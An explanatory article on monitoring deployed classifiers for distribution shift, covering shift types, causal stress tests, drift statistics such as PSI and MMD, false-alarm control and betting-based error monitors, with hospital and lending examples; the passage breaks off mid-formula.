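# Causal stress tests and statistical drift monitoring for deployed classifiers

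## What can change after a classifier is deployed

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who will or will not develop sepsis, or borrowers who will default or repay. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes and measure its accuracy on other past cases. A hospital or bank then uses it on new cases every day. The measured accuracy holds only while the new cases resemble the old ones, and often they stop doing so. Two families of methods address this problem. Drift monitoring compares incoming data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ. A causal stress test deliberately alters one part of the data, or of a model of the data, and measures the effect on the classifier's performance.

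### A sepsis alert in the spring of 2020

The University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the spurious alerts to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been decent evidence of sepsis, but many patients now had a fever caused by a virus.

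Other hospitals saw the same surge. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's own article about these findings gives two possible reasons. The first is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. The second is distribution shift, which means any difference between the reference data (labelled cases from a period when the classifier's performance was known) and the live data it scores in use. Either could raise the number of alerts, so the rise alone doesn't establish that the model was breaking down.

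Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can measure how well the classifier performs. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true. Both depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

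A real decline in a classifier's performance can look small to hospital staff. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example of 100 consecutive intensive-care patients, of whom 11 have sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008–2010 misses one more of the 11 and raises seven more false alarms among the other 89 when it is used on patients from 2017–2019. Recall drops by about nine percentage points and precision also drops, but doctors are unlikely to notice one extra missed patient in a hundred.

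Changes after deployment are harder to notice when the stakes are high. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only through a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after the lending decision. If the bank refuses an applicant, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. In medicine, clinicians check models by hand and sporadically, using averages that can hide worse performance for one group of patients, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

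Staff also act on the score, which can change the outcome it predicts. If a nurse responds to an alert with early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the records show a false alarm, even if the antibiotics prevented the sepsis. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model can also harm patients while its AUROC holds steady or rises.

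### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs (age, temperature, income) and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X), which a classifier tries to learn, is the probability of each outcome for a case with given inputs. P(Y) is the overall frequency of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among cases with a given outcome. The standard types of shift are defined by which of these distributions changes.

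**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned from younger patients and is then used on older ones. This shift can cause errors even though the rule linking inputs to outcomes still holds, because the classifier learned only an approximation of that rule. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) notes that learning from finite data favours simple functions that fit well where the training cases were dense, and the new cases may lie elsewhere.

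**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia predictor that flags 0.1% of patients in late summer and 5% in January. Suppose that cough is the only input, and that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient with a cough has pneumonia is about 0.8% when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and about 30% when 5% do. For a classifier that flags every cough, this chance is the precision, which therefore rises from 0.8% to 30% while recall stays at 80%. AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class.

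**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same inputs now go with a different chance of the outcome. For example, Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes an analysis of cardiovascular risk models in which predicted risks drifted away from observed ones over the years, most plausibly because more people were taking cholesterol-lowering statins.

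These categories can overlap. The cough example is label shift by definition, but it is also concept drift because P(Y|X) rose from 0.8% to 30%. Some authors avoid this overlap by using "concept drift" only when P(X) stays the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) says only that P(X) *may* stay the same. This wider definition is more practical, because a classifier that has learned the wrong P(Y|X) is wrong whether or not P(X) has changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can also hold at the same time, when the inputs determine the label with certainty. Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several factors usually change at once.

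### When only the recording changes

All of this assumes that the classifier's inputs still mean what they used to mean. A pipeline fault breaks that assumption by changing how a system records or computes a value, even though the patient or customer has not changed.

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive-care units, which changed the item code for heart rate from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. AUROC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 around the switch. When they grouped the codes by clinical meaning, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input, the largest fall was 0.06, which suggests that most of the damage came from relabelling. Coding changes can have the same effect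 on a national scale. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%, according to a study of 18 million adults cited by Finlayson and colleagues.

Leest and colleagues make the distinction precise by separating the true value X from the recorded value X\*. Their running example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them will leave. If a database join fails and the system fills in zeros for users it cannot match to their listening history, recorded activity also falls, but nobody's reasons for leaving have changed. The two events can look identical in the input data. The join failure also looks like concept drift, because many contented listeners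 are now recorded as having zero activity, so P(Y|X\*) changes while P(Y|X) does not.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A change in the listeners may call for retraining, but a failed join needs to be repaired, since retraining on its zeros would teach the classifier something false. Butler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a fictional hospital's sepsis model failed after a move to a new site. Investigators tried importance weighting, which weights labelled cases so that together they resemble the new population, but it barely helped. The model had failed because the two sites used different monitoring equipment, and calibrating the measurements fixed the problem.

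### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

The letters P(X) and P(Y|X) do not record any of this. Two situations with the same statistics can have different causes, and describing the difference takes a causal graph: a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Butler and colleagues use one with three main variables:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

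An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else held constant, would change the likelihood of B. A structural causal model adds an equation to each node. Smoking depends on a noise term that stands for everything outside the diagram. Lung cancer depends on smoking and a second noise term, and weight loss depends on lung cancer and a third. Each equation and its noise term form a *mechanism*, which determines one variable from its direct causes. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in another.

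An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a variable or mechanism that leaves the other mechanisms alone. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Suppose that 1% of a population has lung cancer, and that noticeable weight loss affects 60% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among people *seen* to have lost weight, about 11% have cancer. If everyone is instead put on a strict diet, this *sets* weight loss to "yes" for the whole population and cuts the arrow leading into it in the causal graph. The share with cancer is still 1%. In the usual notation, P(cancer | weight loss) is 11% and P(cancer | do(weight loss)) is 1%. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A count of storks may help to predict births, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

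Butler and colleagues note that age, occupational hazards and social circumstances also affect the link between smoking and cancer. If these three variables were the only ones involved, the probability of cancer would be the same whether we observed that someone smoked or intervened to make them smoke. Predictions of an intervention's effect will be wrong if they rely on a graph that omits such common causes.

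Interventions can also alter a mechanism without fixing a variable's value. For example, a health service might widen lung-cancer screening so that doctors catch the disease earlier and only 30% of patients have lost weight by the time of diagnosis. Only the mechanism leading from cancer to weight loss has changed. Smoking is as common as before, and in this simplified example so is cancer. But the probability that a patient with weight loss has cancer falls from 11% to about 6%, and a classifier that relied on weight loss will miss patients it used to catch. The Michigan sepsis alert fits the same pattern, because the virus gave fever an additional cause and so made it weaker evidence of sepsis.

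### Which way the arrow points

Some classifiers predict an effect from its causes, and others predict a cause from its effects, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues call these causal and anticausal prediction. It isn't always obvious which one a classifier is doing. For images, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a dermatologist labels a skin lesion "suspicious" by looking at a photograph, editing the photograph could have changed the label, so the photograph is a cause of the label. If the label is a biopsy result instead, the edit could not have changed it, and the same photograph is an effect of the label.

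The direction decides what the inputs can reveal. Take the anticausal case, where disease produces symptoms, and let the disease become more common. More people now have the symptoms, so the inputs move, and so do the classifier's outputs. Lipton and colleagues prove this for label shift. With two classes, the share of cases that the classifier flags is

recall × P(Y=1) + false-positive rate × P(Y=0)

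and label shift leaves both rates as they were. In the cough example the flagged share rises from about 10.1% to 13.5% as pneumonia goes from 0.1% to 5% of patients. So long as the recall differs from the false-positive rate, and the training data contained both classes, the flagged share changes if and only if the disease frequency does. Nobody needs a single new diagnosis to see it.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and existing debt, both of which affect whether they will repay. Interest rates rise after the loans go out, and more borrowers default at every level of income and debt. P(Y|X) has changed, but applicants' incomes and debts may look the same as before. If they do, the scores will too, because a fixed classifier computes them from the inputs alone. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that, without labels, a detector can find only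 changes that also shift the inputs. A better statistical test would not help the lender, because the unlabeled data do not contain the information needed to detect the change.

Many real classifiers use both causes and effects of the label they predict. A sepsis score might use age, which comes before the disease, and fever, which comes after it. Theoretical results that assume a single causal direction can therefore suggest where to look, but they aren't guaranteed to hold.

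Drift monitoring checks whether something has changed. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for testing data, describes statistical tests of whether a batch of incoming data comes from the same distribution as the training data. Where labels exist, monitoring can also check whether accuracy has changed. Causal stress testing estimates how a classifier would perform under a specified change. Lafrance and colleagues fit a structural causal model to existing data, alter a chosen mechanism by stated amounts, and score the classifier on the resulting data. Before making its first loan, and months before any default, the lender could test the effect of a weaker link between income and repayment, though it would learn only about the changes someone thought to test.

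## Monitoring feature and prediction distributions

While a bank waits to learn which borrowers will default, it can compare its current customers with those whose records it used to build its credit score, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Hospitals can do the same with laboratory results or X-ray images. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it can start in the first week of deployment.

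### Setting up a monitor

Setting up a drift monitor requires choosing a reference window, a live window, a statistic that measures the difference between them, an alarm threshold, and a response to alarms.

The reference window holds the older cases that count as normal. For monitoring scores, it should hold cases the classifier did not train on, because classifiers are often more confident on their training cases than on others. With a fixed reference window, slow changes add up until they become visible, but a window that moves forward each month can miss them because each month resembles the one before.

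A short window of live data gives an earlier warning but holds fewer cases. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the latest 14 days of hospital data, partly because patients stayed just under two weeks on average. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 4,000 chest X-rays per window in most of its experiments. A large radiology provider might collect that many in days, but a small one would need months.

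The monitor can compare inputs, scores or both. Scores are convenient because each case has only a few, but du Pisanie and colleagues warn that two changes in the inputs can cancel out. If applicants' incomes fall and their debts fall too, the average predicted default rate may not change.

An alarm should normally start an investigation, because the statistic doesn't show what caused the change. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that runs credit checks on everyone for marketing. This adds an enquiry to every customer's file. A credit score that counts recent enquiries as a sign of risk then rates all the customers as riskier, although none of them has changed. Dolin and colleagues would follow an alarm about the data with a separate test on newly labelled cases. The test checks whether M₀ − M₁ exceeds τ, where M₀ is the classifier's performance before deployment, M₁ is its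 performance now, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will accept.

Retraining automatically after every alarm is risky. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models* (2026) tested classifiers that learn continuously from a stream of cases, with and without a detector that triggers adaptation. Frequent false alarms made the classifiers less accurate in nearly all the combinations tested. Correct alarms clearly helped on one dataset, but on another the error was higher after a correct alarm than with no detector.

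### Five statistics

The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** compares one numerical feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of cases in a window with a value of x or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|

If 40% of reference patients and 55% of live patients are 60 or younger, and the gap is no wider at any other age, then D = 0.15. The test converts D into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. With 1,000 cases in each window, a D above about 0.06 gives a p-value below 0.05.

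In very large windows, even trivial differences are statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, there are 100,000 customers at each date, and the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, but few lenders would rebuild a credit score because of a change of half a percentage point.

The **population stability index (PSI)** is the usual measure in banking. An analyst sorts a feature or score into bins. If qⱼ is the share of reference cases in bin j and pⱼ is the share of live cases, then

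PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The half-percentage-point change in the share of men gives a PSI of only 0.0001.

These cut-offs do not depend on sample size, so they can cause false alarms in small windows. When nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) × (1/n_ref + 1/n_live). With ten bins, 50 live cases and a very large reference window, that average is about 0.18. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that the usual approach calls for too many rebuilds in small samples and too few in large ones. To correct this, du Pisanie and colleagues describe simulating thousands of live windows of the right size from the reference proportions, computing PSI for each, and using the 95th percentile as the threshold. PSI also becomes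 infinite if a bin is empty in one window but not the other.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids the infinities by comparing each window with the average of the two. With mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2,

JS = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ / mⱼ)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It has no natural alarm threshold either, but the same kind of simulation can supply one.

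**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares many features at once. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives the similarity of two cases. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are random reference cases and y and y′ are random live cases, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. The result is above zero when cases resemble others from their own window more than they resemble cases from the other one. To get a p-value, the analyst repeatedly shuffles cases between the windows and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large. MMD can detect a change in how two features go together even if each feature looks the same by itself.

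A **domain classifier** is a second classifier that tries to tell reference cases from live ones. The analyst trains it on half the data and tests it on the rest. According to DataEval's *Drift*, an AUROC of 0.5 suggests no drift and a value near 1 indicates large drift. The domain classifier also shows which live cases look most unusual. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) suggests labelling those cases first and checking the original classifier on them. This helps when only a few cases can be labelled, but it will probably understate the classifier's overall performance because these cases are the least familiar.

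### A silent failure and a misleading alarm

Suppose a classifier has a single binary input X, which is 1 in half of all cases. The outcome Y occurs in 80% of cases with X = 1 and in 20% of cases with X = 0. The classifier predicts Y = X, so its accuracy, precision and recall are all 0.80.

If the link between X and Y weakens, so that the outcome occurs in 65% of cases with X = 1 and 35% of cases with X = 0, accuracy and precision fall to 0.65. But X is still 1 in half of all cases, the classifier still flags half of all cases, and the overall outcome rate is still 50% (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5).

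Suppose instead that the link stays the same but the share of cases with X = 1 falls from 50% to 20%. PSI is then (0.2 − 0.5) ln(0.2/0.5) + (0.8 − 0.5) ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.42, well above the 0.25 cut-off, although accuracy and precision do not change.

The table gives the values all five statistics would have for both changes in very large windows. The MMD kernel is 1 if two cases have the same X and 0 otherwise.

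| | Before | Link weakens | Fewer cases with X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Frequency of the outcome | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KS statistic | – | 0 | 0.30 |
| PSI | – | 0 | 0.42 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | – | 0 | 0.07 |
| MMD² | – | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC of domain classifier | – | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
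| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Like the lender's rising defaults, the weaker link cannot be detected in unlabelled data. In this case, even counting outcomes would not help, because their overall frequency is the same. Detecting the change requires matching each outcome to its case.

The large alarm in the last column is harder to judge because recall falls to 0.50. Out of 1,000 cases, the classifier now misses 160 true ones, up from 100, because more of the true cases have X = 0. That could matter a great deal for a cancer screen. But the classifier's prediction is no less reliable for any individual case, and retraining for accuracy would produce the same rule. To catch more of the true cases, a hospital would have to find a better input or flag everyone.

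### False alarms

Suppose a hospital tests 22 features separately and raises an alarm whenever a p-value is below 0.05. If the distributions haven't changed, each test has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. If the tests are also independent, the chance of no alarms is 0.95²² ≈ 0.32, so the hospital has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each p-value must be below 0.05/22 ≈ 0.0023, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% even if the features are correlated. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. If the share of patients with a certain trait rises from 50% to 55% and the live window holds 500 patients, a single test at the 5% level would detect the change about 61% of the time. With the correction, it would do so only about 21% of the time, and the hospital would need around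 1,100 patients to get back to 61%.

DataEval's software also offers a correction based on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This correction is more sensitive than Bonferroni when several features have changed together, but it allows some false alarms among the real ones.

Repeating the tests over time further increases the risk of false alarms. A single test run at the 5% level on 30 independent days has a 79% chance of at least one. *What Changed* (2026), a benchmark of drift detectors, warns that running an ordinary test on every new block of data invalidates its stated error rate. Correcting for 22 features on each of 30 days would require a threshold of 0.05/660, or less than one in 10,000. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated looks at accumulating data, are usually a better choice.

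Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 features. With a PSI threshold of 0.2 and no real change, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 cases a day. Singh then made the recorded ages drift upwards by 20 years over ten days. The KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days and PSI on 84%, compared with 46% for a domain classifier and none for MMD with default settings. This is not a general ranking, because a change in one feature out of 14 suits tests that are run on each feature separately.

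Singh's results on corrections are less useful. The paper states that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results list identical counts with and without it. The counts for the KS test are also suspiciously low, at no more than 0.4 days out of 30, when a single valid test at the 5% level should average 1.5 days.

False-alarm figures from different studies can also be hard to compare because a detector often raises several alarms for one change, as *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) points out. Most earlier studies either ignore the repeats or count each one as a false alarm, so the same detector can look reliable in one study and noisy in another. A hospital choosing a detector would do better to compare how long each one takes to detect a change, how long it typically runs between false alarms and what share of changes it misses, all under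 one stated rule for repeats.

### When unlabelled data are enough

Under label shift, unlabelled data can reveal how common the outcome has become, as well as the fact that something has changed. Write r for the classifier's recall, f for its false-positive rate and q for the new frequency of the outcome. The method of Lipton and colleagues, black-box shift estimation, solves the earlier formula for the flagged share for q:

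q = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

The hospital measures r and f on labelled reference data and the flagged share on live data. In the earlier cough example, r was 0.8 and f was 0.1. If a clinic flags 13.5% of this week's patients, the estimated frequency of pneumonia is (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 5%.

With more than two classes, the confusion matrix C replaces r and f. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of reference cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i. If μ lists the share of live cases receiving each prediction, and w lists the ratio of new to old frequency for each class, then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. Developers can use these ratios as importance weights when they retrain the classifier for the new frequencies.

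As before, P(X|Y) must be unchanged and the reference data must contain every class. C must also be invertible, which for two classes means that r and f differ. The classifier does not need to be accurate or unbiased, but a weak one gives noisier estimates because dividing by a small r − f magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 live patients, the 5% estimate above has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If recall were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the margin would be about 10 points.

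Developers can check the confusion matrix in advance, but the flagged share alone cannot confirm that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. Assuming the wrong kind of shift can cause a large error. In the worked example, the share of cases with X = 1 fell to 20% through covariate shift. An analyst who assumed label shift would put r = 0.8, f = 0.2 and a flagged share of 0.2 into the formula and conclude that the outcome's prevalence had fallen to zero. Applying the old probabilities to the new mix, as covariate shift implies, gives the correct figure of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Both calculations are based on the same unlabelled data, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of how the cases arise. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels depend on similar assumptions.

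### Evidence from images and hospital records

Rabanser and colleagues ran an influential early comparison of drift monitors in 2019. They altered two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, and counted how often each monitor detected the shift at the 5% significance level. The best overall was a set of KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 live images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A domain classifier did poorly with little data, detecting 21% of the shifts from 100 images but 67% from 10,000.

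Removing images from one class was among the hardest changes to detect. Even the best monitor detected it only 40% of the time with 1,000 images. The removal is a pure label shift, so in theory the distribution of predictions must change, but the theory doesn't establish how many images a test needs to detect that change.

Some alarms were correct, but the changes they flagged did no harm. For example, the monitors detected that the reference and live images showed objects from opposite sides, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Many researchers had treated the two sets as random samples from the same source.

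Kore and colleagues studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier that detects 14 findings. Their monitor combined a compressed version of each image with the classifier's outputs and applied MMD to windows of 500 images. It raised an alarm after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC stayed roughly level throughout.

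Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor substitute for monitoring the data. That is true if the aim is to notice a new kind of patient, but the same result means that the alarm was not evidence that the classifier had become less accurate. The AUROC also did not measure detection of COVID-19, which was not one of the 14 findings. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, so a few dips below 0.05 could be due to chance.

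Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images per window, the combined monitor detected the change when an extra 5% of the live window came from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. Because of this difference, which they could not explain, a single threshold may protect some groups of patients better than others. Detection also depended on sample size. When they added male patients, the p-value fell below 0.05 at an extra 40% with 4,000 images, but it never fell below 0.1 with 500 images.

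Monitoring the inputs can also show that a performance check no longer reflects current conditions. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks its classifier every month on 90 men and 10 women, because that was once its mix of patients. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 8% of men and 25% of women. The check gives an error rate of about 10%, and would still do so if the hospital's patient mix reversed and the true rate rose to 23%.

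Subasri and colleagues monitored a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They applied MMD to the model's outputs and detected differences between age groups and between types of hospital, as well as changes at one hospital in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. They detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test, troponin, to a more sensitive version. They also detected none over the pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day rolling window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, that averaging over months had hidden.

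Some of these shifts substantially reduced the model's performance. After the changes in blood-test ordering, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining the model after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not at all. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing. It scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main diagnostic groups the paper describes.

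Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested whether alarms track harm. In two chest X-ray classifiers, they shifted the internal representation of each image, the list of numbers from which a classifier's last layer computes its outputs. They chose directions that have no effect on the last layer's computation, so every output stayed the same to at least 12 decimal places. An MMD monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, and one on the outputs raised none.

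They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The representation monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%. But the size of the representation shift was no better than a simple average at predicting how much the classifier's probabilities would worsen, as measured by the Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes). The average change in the predicted probabilities predicted this with less than half the error. The representation monitor did best at predicting loss of AUROC. Both classifiers fell short of the study's own minimum quality, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, although two better classifiers gave the same result in the trials with unchanged outputs.

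Badea and colleagues recommend different responses to different alarms. A shift in the representation is a reason to check the scanner and image processing, even if the predictions look stable. Human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version of the classifier should depend on a monitor that someone has tested against the kind of harm that matters.

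## Monitoring accuracy when labels are late, missing or changed by treatment

In the earlier worked example, comparing inputs or scores could not reveal that the link between X and Y had weakened, but a hospital that matched each prediction to its outcome would have seen the error rate rise from 20% to 35%. The most direct performance monitor counts errors as outcomes arrive. The hospital must still decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm and find a way to check the count every day without eventually causing a false alarm.

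### A test based on betting

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed a test for harmful distribution shifts in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Suppose a classifier got 12.5% of 1,000 labelled reference cases wrong.

1. The hospital chooses a tolerance, which is the largest rise in the error rate it will accept. Here it is 5 percentage points.
2. The 12.5% may come from a lucky sample, so the hospital computes an upper confidence bound on the reference error rate. Suppose the bound is 15%, with at most a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher.
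3. Adding the tolerance to the bound gives an alarm line of 20%.
4. Each time an outcome arrives, the hospital updates a lower confidence bound on the live error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound passes 20%.

The lower bound has to hold at every moment simultaneously, because the hospital looks at it after every case. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each outcome arrives, that the classifier's prediction is wrong. The gambler's money is multiplied by

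1 + λ(Z − m)

where Z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, m is the alarm line and λ sets the size of the bet. With m = 0.2 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the money by 1.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average.

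A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1-in-40 chance of *ever* reaching $40 (Ville's inequality). The hospital raises its alarm at $40, so the chance of a false alarm from this source is at most 2.5% over the whole life of the monitor. The reference bound adds at most another 2.5%. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of an ordinary confidence bound quickly exceeded its nominal 10% when they recalculated the bound as data came in. Bonferroni-style corrections were more cautious than the betting bound and so would have taken longer to detect real changes.

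Larger rises in the error rate trigger the alarm sooner. If the error rate jumps to 40%, the gambler reaches $40 after about 40 cases. At 30% it takes around 200 cases with λ = 1, or around 140 with a better-chosen λ of 0.625. The monitor can adjust λ as it goes, as long as each bet depends only on earlier cases.

The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it altered images and set an alarm for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently set off the alarm. Moving them sideways or up and down did, although this was arguably the mildest change to a human eye. A monitor that compared only the images could have reacted to all three changes.

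This betting bound assumes that the live error rate is constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle a drifting rate with a different bound, which tracks the average error rate since deployment. That average can be slow to reflect a recent failure. If a classifier has handled 10,000 cases with 12.5% errors and its error rate then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 3,750 cases to reach 20%.

To avoid this, the hospital can start a new test with every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This limits how often false alarms occur, but gives up the lifetime limit on them. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, so δ = 0.0001 gives an average of at least 10,000 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector for harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay when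 the increase in loss is larger.

Betting also works without labels, but then it detects change instead of harm. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell older data from recent data and bet on its guesses. A correct guess multiplies the money by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. An alert is raised when the money reaches $100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. In simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera, the monitor detected a degraded camera after 15 rounds on average, but it did not measure whether the aircraft was steering any worse.

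### Late and scarce labels

Label delay adds to the time a monitor needs to detect a rise in errors. Suppose a hospital discharges ten patients a day and predicts which of them will return within 30 days. If the error rate jumps to 40%, the betting test needs about 40 labelled cases, which take four days to collect and another 30 days to label. By then the hospital has scored about 340 patients with a failing classifier.

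Delay can also bias the measured error rate, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. For example, suppose a bank makes 1,000 one-year loans to people its classifier expects to repay, and 100 of them eventually default. After six months, the bank may know of 60 defaults and 40 early repayments. The classifier was wrong about 60% of the loans with known outcomes, but its error rate across all 1,000 is 10%. The bank can prevent this bias by waiting until all the loans from a given month have reached the end of their term, but this delays the measurement by a full year.

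A faster substitute for the true label sometimes exists. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that these surrogates may be noisy or become less reliable over time. A hospital that relies on a surrogate has to monitor it as well as the classifier.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many substitute labels with a few true ones. A second model supplies synthetic labels, and the true labels correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

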